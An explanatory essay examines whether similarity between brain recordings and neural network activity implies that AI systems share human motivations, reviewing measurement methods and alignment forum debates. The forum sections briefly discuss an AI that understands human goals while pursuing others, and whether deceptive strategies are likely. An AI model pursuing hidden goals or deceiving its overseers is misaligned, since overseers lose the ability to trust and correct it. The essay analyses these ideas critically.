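# What similarity between brains and neural networks shows about shared motivation

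## Representation, valuation and the inference between them

Artificial neural networks trained on images or text develop internal activity that partly matches activity in the human brain. When a person and a language model are given the same story, a fairly simple statistical model can use the network's internal activity to predict some of the activity in the person's language cortex. Similar results hold for pictures and visual cortex. Neuroscientists use the match to study the brain. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, also see it as a reason for optimism about motivation. They argue that a system that organises the world as people do may want, or may easily come to want, roughly what people want. Other writers reject that inference because two agents can agree on every fact of a situation and still want opposite things.

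### Networks, language models and brain recordings

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, or simulated neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with a target and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network can do the task, although nobody wrote down the rules it uses. *The Story So Far*, an introduction on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes language models as "grown, not built" for this reason. But the person running the network can inspect every unit and see which ones become active for a given input, which nobody can do with a brain.

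A language model is a neural network trained on text. It is first trained on a prediction objective, which rewards correct guesses about missing or upcoming input, usually the next word. Companies then add post-training, which uses examples, feedback or reward to shape the model's behavior and turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Many brain comparisons use models, such as GPT-2, that went through only the first stage, so we can learn little from those comparisons about what post-training adds.

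Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures human brain activity through blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a delay of a few seconds. It covers the whole brain, but each measurement combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and responses to neighbouring words blur together. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields of neural currents from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond, but locates their origin only roughly. Electrodes on or in the brain are precise in both time and location, but most people who have them are epilepsy patients, and the electrodes cover only the areas their doctors chose. To compare a brain with a network, researchers give both the same stimuli. They then either fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the network's activity (an encoding model) or check whether pairs of stimuli that produce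 similar activity in the brain also do so in the network (representational similarity analysis).

### What the inference claims

A representation is a pattern of activity in a brain or network that carries information about something and is used in later processing. A prediction is a guess about input that is missing or still to come. Valuation is the process of assigning worth to options or outcomes, which guides choice. A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards. A system's motivation is what it is disposed to bring about or avoid, across situations and even when that means giving something up. These two conditions exclude flukes. One helpful answer is weaker evidence of a model's motivation than continued helpfulness when the wording changes and a different answer would earn a higher score. None of these definitions requires consciousness or feeling.

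With these terms, the inference runs as follows:

1. Networks trained on images or text represent the world much as human brains do.
2. What a system is motivated to do depends on how it represents the world.
3. So these networks are probably motivated much as people are.

Hardly anyone puts it so baldly, but the bare version makes it easier to see where the more careful versions lean.

The evidence for premise 1 is real but uneven. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations*, found that the larger a language model is, the more closely the structure of its word representations matches fMRI responses. Another version of the paper, *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), tested three families of models, two fMRI datasets and three ways of lining up the two spaces. The correct concept was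 among the ten closest matches for up to about 25% of concepts, compared with well under 1% for guessing, so even the best set-up missed about three concepts in four with ten tries at each. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* reports a similar trend with size, with prediction of brain activity in three subjects improving by about 15% as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

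Reviews of the field are more cautious than single results. *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, a survey of more than 30 studies, found the accumulated evidence ambiguous, partly because some metrics are less conservative than others, but it found the link between brain similarity and model size and quality somewhat encouraging. The Foom magazine article *Language models resemble more than just language cortex* describes commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". But Badr AlKhamissi, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL and first author of the preprint it covers, says in the article that the similarity is "probably" improving and adds, "We're not 100% sure about it."

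Even if premise 1 is true, it matters why. In *Brain–Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) consider 25 recent fMRI studies in light of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that models converge on a representation of the real world as they grow and improve. If that is the explanation, brains and networks match because both have adapted to the same world. This would support premise 1 but do little to support the conclusion, since agents with very different wants can live in the same world.

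The word "depends" in premise 2 is ambiguous. Wanting requires representation, since a person with no concept of money cannot want money. If that is all "depends" means, the premise is true, but it shows only that a network with human-like representations *could* have human-like wants. The conclusion follows only if representation also determines what a system wants, or at least biases it strongly in one direction. That is a much stronger claim, and the usual brain comparisons do not test it.

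The most modest claim about what brains and networks share is that both represent some of the same features of the world, such as the difference between animals and tools or between a question and a command. A good match between a network and language or visual cortex is directly relevant to this claim.

A stronger claim is that brains and neural networks share representations of what people value. The network's activity would then carry information about which outcomes people welcome or dread and what they call unfair, organised roughly as it is in a human brain. Evidence for this has to come from stimuli that differ in how much they matter to people, because a good match averaged over a half-hour story could be due almost entirely to grammar and topic.

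The strongest claim is shared motivation, or motivational convergence, which means that the two systems rank outcomes alike and act on those rankings. Only choices can show this, preferably choices where following the ranking means giving something up. A person can represent what others value in great detail without valuing it. For example, a market researcher may know better than any customer which perfume will sell, yet dislike every perfume in the shop.

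### Direction of fit

Philosophers can describe the market researcher's position using the established distinction between cognitive attitudes, such as believing, suspecting and expecting, and conative attitudes, such as desiring, wishing and hoping. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the two are commonly separated by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match how things are (mind-to-world fit), whereas things are supposed to come to match a desire (world-to-mind fit).

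The idea goes back to an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. At the end the two lists may be identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. Michael Thompson (1998) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Intention* that when a list and the basket don't match, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

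Mark Platts turned the example into a general rule in 1979. Being false is a failing in a belief and a reason to give it up, but being unsatisfied is not a failing in a desire. Michael Smith then tried to replace the talk of "aims" and "failings" with an account of the different functional roles the two states play. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person who holds it sees that it is not raining, whereas a desire for rain tends to persist and disposes the person to bring rain about, if that is possible. There are exceptions, since some supporters stop wanting their team to win once it is four goals down, and some people keep a belief despite seeing evidence against it. Smith's version still has an advantage for studying machines, because it describes the difference in terms of cause and effect, which an experiment can in principle detect.

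A thief and a guard may both know a building's floor plan, camera positions and shift times. If somebody moves a camera, both have to correct their picture of the building in the same way. But if the jewels are still in the safe at dawn, the night has gone well for the guard and badly for the thief, and neither has any fact to correct. The guard also has a good representation of what the thief wants, and uses it to stop the thief from getting it.

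The case of the thief and the guard shows that shared knowledge does not guarantee shared goals. Shared knowledge could still be evidence of shared goals, and the inference claims only a probability. The thief and the guard do have many wants in common, such as being paid and not being shot. But those wants come from their human bodies and upbringings, and an observer would have predicted them without seeing the floor plans. The dispute is, in effect, whether a language model's resemblance to the brain is more like the two men's shared knowledge of the floor plans or their shared humanity.

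Brains may not separate expectations neatly from desires. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, wrote that brains have a distinction between the two "cleanly baked into the algorithms". Nora Belrose, who co-wrote "AI is easy to control", disputed this, especially the word "clean". Belrose replied that beliefs and desires get mixed up all the time and that the line between them is not particularly sharp. Byrnes has in mind a specific anatomy, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises as a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained network and learns from experience. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning.

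If that anatomy is right, a language model that matches language cortex matches a part of the brain that learns, and the comparison leaves out the part that sets goals. If Belrose is right, cortical representations may include some valuation, and a network that closely matches them might share a little of it. That second possibility is worth testing, but a blurred boundary between beliefs and desires does not show that a network has copied any of the desires.

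### The argument on the forums

Most of the explicit argument about the inference has taken place in comment threads. After a reader linked the paper by Li and colleagues on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, one commenter asked people who think a future general-purpose AI might pick its values at random whether the result suggested a narrower choice, limited to values that human language and visuospatial cognition push towards. Another user replied, more conservatively, that the result pointed to linguistic features that humans and AIs share, some of them probably relevant to alignment, but did not necessarily limit the space of AI values. The commenter could not see how there could be shared features without that limit. The other user answered that an AI could represent human values without any motivation to pursue them, and that its representations could include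 all the human ones and others besides. The commenter took this last point as a concession that the values are not random, or that they are random but some are more likely than others.

This is correct as a claim about probability, since a system whose concepts resemble ours will more readily form goals that we could describe. But that doesn't necessarily make it more likely to form goals that people would endorse, because the concept of honesty is as useful to a swindler as to a witness. The commenter also compared the finding to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that came to play more like humans without studying human games. That comparison works against the argument, because the rules of the game define winning, so AlphaZero and human players had the same goal from the start.

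Another participant in the thread questioned the word "brain-like", arguing that adding long numbers by the method children learn at school hardly makes a program human, because the method is just a natural way to solve the problem.

A related argument appears in *All of Ilio's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong record of a user who describes themselves as a cognitive neuroscientist. Ilio objects to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Ilio thinks the thesis assumes that designers can choose freely among an enormous number of possible functions, when the intelligent behaviours anyone can actually build are probably rare. Ilio applies this to the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, arguing that a system that really picked its goal at random would not make paperclips. That may well be so, but paperclips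 are a human idea, and the machine in the example is still a catastrophe. According to the reply to Ilio, a dangerous system would understand human goals "very well, probably better than humans do themselves", but something else would motivate it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, made the same distinction in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (So8res, 2023), a response to the essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope. He accused the essay of confusing the claim that an AI will be able to work out what humans want, which nobody disputes, with the claim that it will care. Pope replied that this misread the essay, whose argument was about the order in which a network learns things. On his account, human values are easy features to learn and to "hook up to decision making", so a growing system would be aligned before it was dangerous.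 This is a better argument than inferring values from representation alone, because it addresses how representation becomes connected to choice. But it is a claim about training, and a comparison between brain scans and a text predictor does not show that connection forming.

Others in the thread looked for evidence of caring in behaviour. One commenter argued that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, does more than understand its users because it also completes tasks for them. The commenter considered this some evidence of caring, as a stranger's help in a time of need would be, but conceded that it was not very strong. Someone else proposed testing whether a system still follows human values in situations unlike its training.

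Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea has argued most strongly from brain comparisons in these discussions. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cirstea wrote that the overlap between human and language-model representations, which appears to grow with scale, suggests that "outer alignment will likely be solved by default" for language models. Outer alignment means giving a system the right objective. Whether the trained system pursues that objective is a separate problem, usually called inner alignment, so Cirstea's conclusion does not extend to shared motivation.

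In a comment on Soares's post, Cirstea offered a longer argument in three steps. First, researchers will find good evidence that models represent the concepts and values that matter for alignment, and the fMRI scaling study is an early example. Second, there will be good reasons to think that deceptive strategies are unlikely, or that the concepts behind them are harder for a model to reach. Third, fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, tends to favour strategies that use the concepts the model can most easily reach. The sceptic who replied largely accepted the third step, suspecting that it was true by definition. The second step would certainly settle the matter if true, but it seemed to the sceptic to assume most of what needed to be shown.

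That left the brain studies, which the sceptic did not consider much evidence. The sceptic wanted proof that a model represents some particular concept really well, and that the concept matters for alignment. In the sceptic's view, the papers showed instead that "you can sort of model brain activations by language model activations", which is different unless the fit is so good that one could rebuild either system from the other without losing what it does. Cirstea largely agreed about relevance, and replied that the papers were mostly examples of how one might measure the match between brains and models. Cirstea added that studies of emotion understanding were somewhat more relevant, as would be Cirstea's own project on moral reasoning.

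## How similarity between a brain and a network is measured

The sceptic who answered Cirstea wanted a match close enough to rebuild one system from the other. Published scores measure a much looser match, and they do not all measure the same thing. A scan may yield thousands of numbers for each picture and a network layer 768, and nobody knows which numbers correspond. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing distances between stimuli, while an encoding model deals with it by fitting a regression.

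### Representational similarity analysis

Suppose the stimuli are pictures of an apple, a cake, a wasp and a snake. In fMRI, the brain's response to each picture is a list of numbers, one for each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue). The researcher calculates the distance between each pair of lists and enters it in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with the four pictures along the top and down the side. The diagonal contains only zeros, because no picture differs from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. That leaves the upper triangle, which holds n(n − 1)/2 distances for n stimuli, or six for four pictures. The researcher then makes a table for the network in the same way and checks whether the two sets of distances agree.

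In this invented example, 1 marks the most similar pair and 6 the most different:

| Pair | Rank in the brain | Rank in the network |
|---|---|---|
| apple, cake | 1 | 2 |
| wasp, snake | 2 | 1 |
| apple, wasp | 3 | 3 |
| cake, wasp | 4 | 4 |
| apple, snake | 5 | 6 |
| cake, snake | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation reduces the comparison to one number. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and k is the number of pairs, then

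ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89

A score of 1 would mean that both systems rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated. Here both systems separate the food from the animals. They differ only in which of the two closest pairs comes first and which of the two most distant pairs comes last.

Real studies use far more stimuli. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, compared activity in visual cortex as people viewed pictures with a language model's activity for written captions of those pictures. They drew 100 pictures at random from those a participant had seen, which gave 4,950 pairs, and correlated the brain's upper triangle with the model's. They repeated this with another 100 unused pictures until none were left, then averaged the correlations. To find where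 in the brain the match was good, they repeated the analysis in a small sphere around each voxel.

### Encoding models

For an encoding model, the researcher runs the stimuli through the network and extracts the activity of one layer. This gives a table X with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. A second table, Y, holds the brain recordings, with the same rows and a column for each voxel or electrode. Ridge regression then looks for the table of weights W that makes this sum as small as possible:

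‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a regression with hundreds or thousands of weights for every voxel could fit the random noise in the recordings. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data and checking the predictions on the rest.

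The real test of a fit is how well it predicts responses to stimuli that were not used in the fitting. Doerig and colleagues held back 515 pictures for this. They predicted each voxel's response from the 768 numbers their language model gave for the pictures' captions, then correlated the predictions with the recordings. Many studies repeat the fit for every layer of the network and report the result for the best layer.

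### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. A brain responds a little differently each time its owner sees the same picture, and the scanner adds noise of its own. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach with those recordings, and researchers get it by checking how well the recordings predict one another. They may compare repeated presentations, two halves of the data, or different people. Dividing by the ceiling gives the brain score:

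brain score = (correlation between predicted and recorded activity) / (noise ceiling)

The choice of ceiling affects what a high score means. For their RSA scores in whole regions, Doerig and colleagues set the ceiling at the correlation between one participant's dissimilarity matrix and the average matrix of the other seven. A model that reaches this ceiling matches a participant's matrix as well as the average of the other seven does. But it treats anything peculiar to one participant as noise, which would be a drawback in a study of what people want, because people's tastes differ.

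A model can also get a high brain score because the ceiling is low. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) reports the often-quoted result that the best language models reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on two of three datasets. Those ceilings were correlations of 0.32 and 0.17. A model that reaches a ceiling of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10), and one that reaches 0.17 accounts for about 3%. The rest may be noise or brain activity that these recordings could not capture reliably. By comparison, the paper cites a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from single cells in monkey visual cortex.

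### What the scores leave out

When RSA uses straight-line distances, shuffling the network's units, rotating the whole set of patterns or multiplying all the activity by a constant does not change the result. So the measure does not depend on which unit does what, which is sensible because no unit in a network has a natural counterpart in the brain. An encoding model is even more permissive, because it can stretch some features, shrink others and give zero weight to any that do not help predict brain activity.

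*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two systems that carry the same two signals. One uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and the other does the reverse. The two would look identical under regression and very dissimilar under RSA. Both results are reasonable, because the systems carry the same information but devote most of their activity to different signals. Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend using several measures where possible and checking whether the conclusion holds across them.

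The fitted map adds a separate prediction for each voxel, and it works for new stimuli. Doerig and colleagues wrote sentences about people, places and food, and their regression predicted more activity in the areas known to respond to each. These included food-selective areas, even though a language model does not get hungry. However, the researcher uses brain data to choose the regression's weights, so the score reflects what a regression can extract from the network as well as how the network is organised. The calculation does not use the network's own readout, which is the set of weights that turns its activity into an output.

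Neither procedure can detect a change of sign. For example, a network might have a unit that is more active the more pleasant a picture is. If the sign of its activity were flipped, so that the snake activated it most and the cake least, every straight-line distance in the matrix would stay the same. In an encoding model, the fitted weight would change sign, but the predictions would stay the same.

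A good fit also does not show that either system uses the information the regression found. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as "linearly readable information", meaning information that a weighted sum can extract. This is a reasonable working definition, but a representation in the full sense is also used in later processing. Sucholutsky and colleagues list as an open problem whether more similar representations will help make behaviour more similar.

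### A standard taken from real animals

The measured similarity between a network and a brain depends on how flexible the map between them is. If the map is too flexible, almost anything will match, and if it is too strict, even two human brains will not. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes using data to decide how flexible the map should be. The method finds the strictest set of maps that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then uses only those maps to test whether a network could pass for another member of the species.

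A good set of maps has to align the same brain area across individuals and also keep different areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between one individual's responses and other individuals' responses in the same area, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses from other areas. A score near 1 means that the areas are well separated.

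One study compared artificial "subjects", copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Even between these copies, linear regression predicted responses in the middle layers only moderately well. The cause was the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its summed input. Before that step, the copies were close to linear transforms of one another. A map that inverted the activation function, applied a linear transform and then reapplied the activation function predicted responses much better, and it also distinguished the layers better. An approximate version of this map gave the best predictions between mice, in recordings from 31 animals and six brain areas. So a mediocre linear fit does not always mean that two systems are very different.

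Thobani and colleagues applied the same approach to people, using fMRI responses to 1,000 pictures in seven visual areas. The results favoured plain ridge regression. Soft matching, which pairs individual voxels or units instead of combining them freely, could not accurately predict one person's responses from another's and was worse at telling areas apart. The more elaborate map did no better than ridge regression, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the nonlinearity.

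For human scans, the new standard is stricter mainly because it requires prediction in both directions. Most studies only predict the brain from the network, so a network can score well even if many of its features have no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can ignore them. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the network from the brain, models that had scored about equally well got clearly different scores. This matters for any argument about motivation, because whatever makes a network choose differently from a person could be among the features that a one-way score ignores. The reverse test can also mislead, because recordings sample only some of a brain's neurons, and a feature that seems to be missing from the brain may be present in neurons that weren't recorded.

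### Results in visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) began the modern line of work with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds and recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Across thousands of networks, those better at naming an object's category also predicted the recordings better. The best network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance, almost double the best earlier model, though nobody had trained it on brain data. One of its middle layers explained 51.7% in V4, an earlier visual area. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of every category label predicted the inferior temporal recordings less well than the best network did, so correct categorization alone could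 not explain the match.

These percentages are lower than the "nearly 100%" of Schrimpf and colleagues partly because Yamins and colleagues squared the correlation before correcting for noise, while Schrimpf and colleagues did not square it. Explaining 48.5% of the explainable variance corresponds to about 70% on the unsquared scale.

Doerig and colleagues compared people's brain responses to photographs with the activity of a model that received only written captions of them. Eight participants each viewed between 9,000 and 10,000 photographs in a high-field scanner, and other people wrote the captions. The model's activity predicted responses across the higher visual areas, and in every visual region the encoding model came close to the level of agreement between participants. Whole captions predicted responses better than lists of the objects in the picture and, in the higher areas, better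 than the captions' nouns or verbs alone. Scrambling the word order of the captions produced almost the same model activity (a correlation of 0.91), so the model's similarity to visual cortex came mostly from the content of a scene rather than from grammar.

Doerig and colleagues also trained image networks to reproduce the language model's activity for a photograph's caption from the photograph alone. With about 48,000 training images, these networks matched higher visual cortex better than almost all of 13 established vision models, some of which had learned from hundreds of millions of images. An otherwise identical network trained on object labels did worse. However, the participants had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, and some may have described the pictures to themselves in words, which would favour a language model.

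Ready-made networks usually differ in size, training and data at once, so comparing them can't show what causes a match with the brain. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues therefore trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, and varied these factors separately. In the largest version, training raised the average correlation with fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. These are raw correlations, not divided by a noise ceiling, which would have raised them. Size mattered less, since increasing the parameter count from 21 million to 1.1 billion across four smaller versions raised the final score by about 11%.

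To test the effect of data, the researchers trained three copies of one network, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite pictures, and one on microscope images of cells, with 10 million images each. All three became more brain-like, but the one trained on everyday photographs became the most so. The match with early visual areas appeared sooner in training than the match with prefrontal areas. The farther a region lay from primary visual cortex, the more training the network needed to reach half its final similarity score there (a correlation of 0.91 across regions). These results fit the idea that networks and brains become similar by adapting to similar images.

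### Results in language cortex

Schrimpf and colleagues established the approach for language by comparing 43 models with three sets of recordings, two from fMRI and one from electrodes on or in the brain, made while people read sentences or listened to stories. GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall. It came close to the ceiling on the two sets recorded during sentence reading, but reached only 32% of it on the five-minute stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), while performance on other language tests, such as judging grammar, was not related to brain scores. Untrained models also scored well above chance, so a brain score does not come entirely from what a network has learned.

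Later studies tested whether the match also extends to the order of processing. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared 22 language models with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Here the regression predicted the model from the brain signal. For nine layers of each model, they found the moment after the start of a word when this prediction was best. Deeper layers matched later brain responses. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99.

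Model size and context both affected the correlation. In a family of models that differed only in size, it was 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion parameters, and 0.44 for the smallest, with 14 million. With nine layers, a correlation of 0.44 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In another model, the correlation rose from 0.19 with no context to 0.93 with 1,000 words of it. Models that read a sentence in both directions at once matched the recordings about as well overall, but their order of processing was much less like the brain's, so one kind of similarity can be high while another is low.

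The title describes the shared order as a "computational path". The result also fits a weaker reading, that both systems start from the word itself and add context later, as many systems that understand speech would have to do. MEG recordings from three people also provide little evidence about where in the brain each step happens.

*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on model size. Ten epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the main analysis used 160 electrodes in eight of them. The models ranged from 82 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models predicted the recordings better, but each increase in size helped less, and performance levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. The same trend held in a family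 of models trained on the same text, so differences in training data cannot explain it.

The earlier fMRI scaling study reported gains up to 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear exactly where the plateau begins. Hong and colleagues' half hour of speech may be too little to detect further gains, since their predictions also improved with more fitting data. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that models will keep becoming more brain-like on this measure as they grow.

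They also found that small models matched the brain best about three-quarters of the way through their layers, while in the largest model of the same-text family, most electrodes matched best within the first quarter. The best match therefore comes well before the layers that produce the model's output, and the gap is wider in the larger model. Those later layers resemble the recordings less, but they are the ones of interest for comparing what two systems do with what they represent.

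### Which parts of the brain the studies cover

Almost all these results come from brain regions that recognise things or process language. Yamins and colleagues recorded from two visual areas. Schrimpf and colleagues took their main scores from the parts of each brain that, in a separate task, responded more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Hong and colleagues chose 160 electrodes where a simpler word model already predicted the activity, and reported on five areas in the temporal and frontal lobes. Doerig and colleagues scanned the whole brain, but their comparisons by region covered only visual cortex.

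The DINOv3 study's results extend furthest forward, into prefrontal cortex. It is easy to read too much into this because people often associate that part of the brain with goals. The prefrontal areas the study names are in and around the inferior frontal gyrus, low on the side of the frontal lobe, and two of them overlap with classical language cortex. None of the headline scores comes from the regions that neuroscientists most often link to valuation, which include the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, on the inner and lower surfaces of the frontal lobe, and the ventral striatum, deep inside the brain.

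Adding those regions to the analysis would help only if the experiment also included a task that engages them, such as choosing between options. Listening to a podcast or saying whether a photograph looks familiar involves no such choice.

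## What produces a high similarity score

An encoding model uses anything in a network's activity that helps it predict the brain recordings. Some of this may be information about meaning that the brain also represents. But the brain also responds to how fast words arrive, how common they are and where they fall in a sentence, and the network's activity reflects all of these too. A high score usually comes from a mixture of such information, so how well it supports shared representations, let alone shared wants, depends on what the mixture contains.

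### Timing, word position and network size

An fMRI measurement tends to be similar to the one taken two seconds earlier, because blood flow changes slowly and the scanner's signal drifts. This autocorrelation can inflate similarity scores when researchers pick test moments at random, because the training data then includes moments just before or after them. A regression can score well just by detecting which moments are close in time, much as you can guess the temperature at 3:10 from the readings at 3:00 and 3:20 without knowing anything about the weather.

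Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of alignment between large language models and brains*, found this problem in the influential study by Schrimpf and colleagues. Using predictors that contained only closeness in time, they reproduced two of the study's main results: models that read from left to right scored higher than models that read in both directions, and brain scores correlated with skill at predicting the next word. Both results practically vanished when the test data came from continuous stretches of the recording.

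Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who has co-written several papers in this field, accepted the criticism in *Open reviews* (2025) but warned against applying it to the whole field. Nastase's spot check suggested that most published studies had tested their models on continuous stretches or on separate stories, though it mainly covered papers Nastase already knew. The correlation with next-word prediction also appears in larger datasets, including fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95. The three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used came from ten, five and five people. The mistake therefore undermines those results more than the general finding that language models predict brain activity.

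Word position and word rate can also produce high scores. Brain activity may rise at the start of a passage and fall towards the end, and a network's activity also reflects how far into the text it is. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, these two simple features predict brain activity about as well as a language model does. Researchers can correct for this by including the features separately in the regression and crediting the network only with the predictive accuracy it adds. Many fMRI studies have included such features since at least 2016.

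Words also carry information about their neighbours. The words in a phrase like "Statue of Liberty" depend on one another, so features of "Liberty" are partly features of "Statue" as well. A regression could therefore use a network's activity for "Liberty" to predict brain activity from before the person hears that word, even if the brain isn't guessing ahead. Several studies have found that a network's activity for a word predicts earlier brain activity in this way, which looks like a sign of guessing ahead. *Language Models*, a commentary in the journal eLife, describes an analysis by Schönmann and colleagues (2026) that explains the finding by the dependence between words instead.

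The size of the network also affects the score. One of the datasets in the Schrimpf study has two experiments, with 384 and 243 samples, while GPT2-xl produces 1,600 numbers for each sample. Penalties and held-out data keep a regression from scoring well by fitting noise, but they don't give all networks an equal chance of a high score. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found that networks whose activity spreads over more dimensions tend to do better on Brain-Score, a well-known set of brain benchmarks. This may be because they contain more of the right features, or just because they contain more features overall.

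### A reanalysis with severe controls

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tried to rule out all of these explanations at once. The paper, from May 2026, reanalyses MEG recordings of 11 people listening to stories and electrode recordings of nine people listening to a podcast and ten watching films. It compares them with six small language models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. To count as aligned with the brain, a model had to pass four tests:

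1. **Prediction.** The model's activity must predict new recordings better than a baseline of simple features does, and better than the best control.
2. **Relations.** Some electrodes or sensors are easier to predict than others. The model's pattern across them must resemble the pattern found by comparing brain recordings with each other, and must do so more closely than any control.
3. **Mechanism.** Jia removed one quantity at a time from the model's features, such as how surprising each word was or where a grammatical unit ended. The removal must harm predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of other responses.
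4. **Reliability.** The result must be large relative to how well brain recordings agree with one another.

The final decision multiplies the results:

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

Each g is 1 if the model passes that test and 0 if it fails. Likewise, c is 1 if the result survives the severe controls, and ρ is 1 if it replicates across people and sessions. A single failure makes G zero, even if the model's predictions are excellent.

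The severe controls are decoys that keep some properties of the model's features and destroy others. One consists of random numbers with as many dimensions as the real features, and another of random numbers with the same autocorrelation. A third uses the real features but shifts them in time, so they no longer line up with the words. Others shuffle the words or blocks of the story, reverse the context, reset it at every sentence or swap the labels of the model's layers. If a decoy predicts the brain as well as the real features do, the score isn't evidence that the model's grasp of the text produced the similarity.

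No model passed any of the four tests. Jia classified all 146 integrated comparisons as explained by controls. Looser rules would have made the results look much more favorable. In the relations test, for instance, 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons showed a positive similarity before Jia subtracted the best control.

Jia also ran positive controls, because the failures would mean little if nothing could pass the tests. An artificial signal planted in simulated recordings passed all four tests. When Jia used the brain recordings from one film session as the "model" for another, they passed the relations test in 744 of 864 comparisons. Simpler checks detected responses to the start of words and, in most of the recordings with usable audio, to changes in loudness.

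Even so, the result is limited. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation to begin with, so the analysis mostly failed to find the basic effect that many labs report, and the controls had little to explain. The comparison was also biased against the models, because the highest of several noisy control scores will tend to beat a single model score even if all of them are equally good. The brain recordings used in place of a model faced an easier test, since they only had to beat a version with the electrodes in shuffled order. In the podcast data they failed even that test overall, so we can learn little from a language model's failure there.

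In addition, 134 of the 146 comparisons come from the MEG dataset, and all of them use data that other groups had processed. Jia acknowledges several of these limits, and grants that severe controls can absorb some genuine language-related signal and that larger models might pass.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), a follow-up a month later, softened the conclusion. It used the same three datasets with eight models, and this time 67 of 432 comparisons beat both the baseline and the controls on prediction (38 of 144 for the films, 29 of 144 for the podcast and none for MEG). But averaged over participants, the best control still did better than the models in every dataset. The raw correlations averaged less than 0.01, and about half were positive, as chance would produce. Together the two papers give good reason to distrust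 a positive score without controls, but they are much weaker evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common.

### Features that networks and brains share

Two of the same datasets, the podcast and the films, look more promising in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026). Paris and Finn first selected the electrodes whose signals a language model could predict better than chance, and added fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. They then asked how much of the model's activity was needed for the prediction.

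To find out, they fitted an ordinary ridge regression and looked for the few patterns that account for most of its predicted brain activity. They traced these patterns back to directions in the model's activity, kept only the first k directions, and fitted the regression again. Performance soon stopped improving as k grew, reaching the full score with only 1–3% of the model's dimensions. For the podcast, the average was 20 dimensions. A method that instead kept the directions in which the model's own activity varies most usually needed hundreds, so those directions differ from the ones that matter for predicting the brain.

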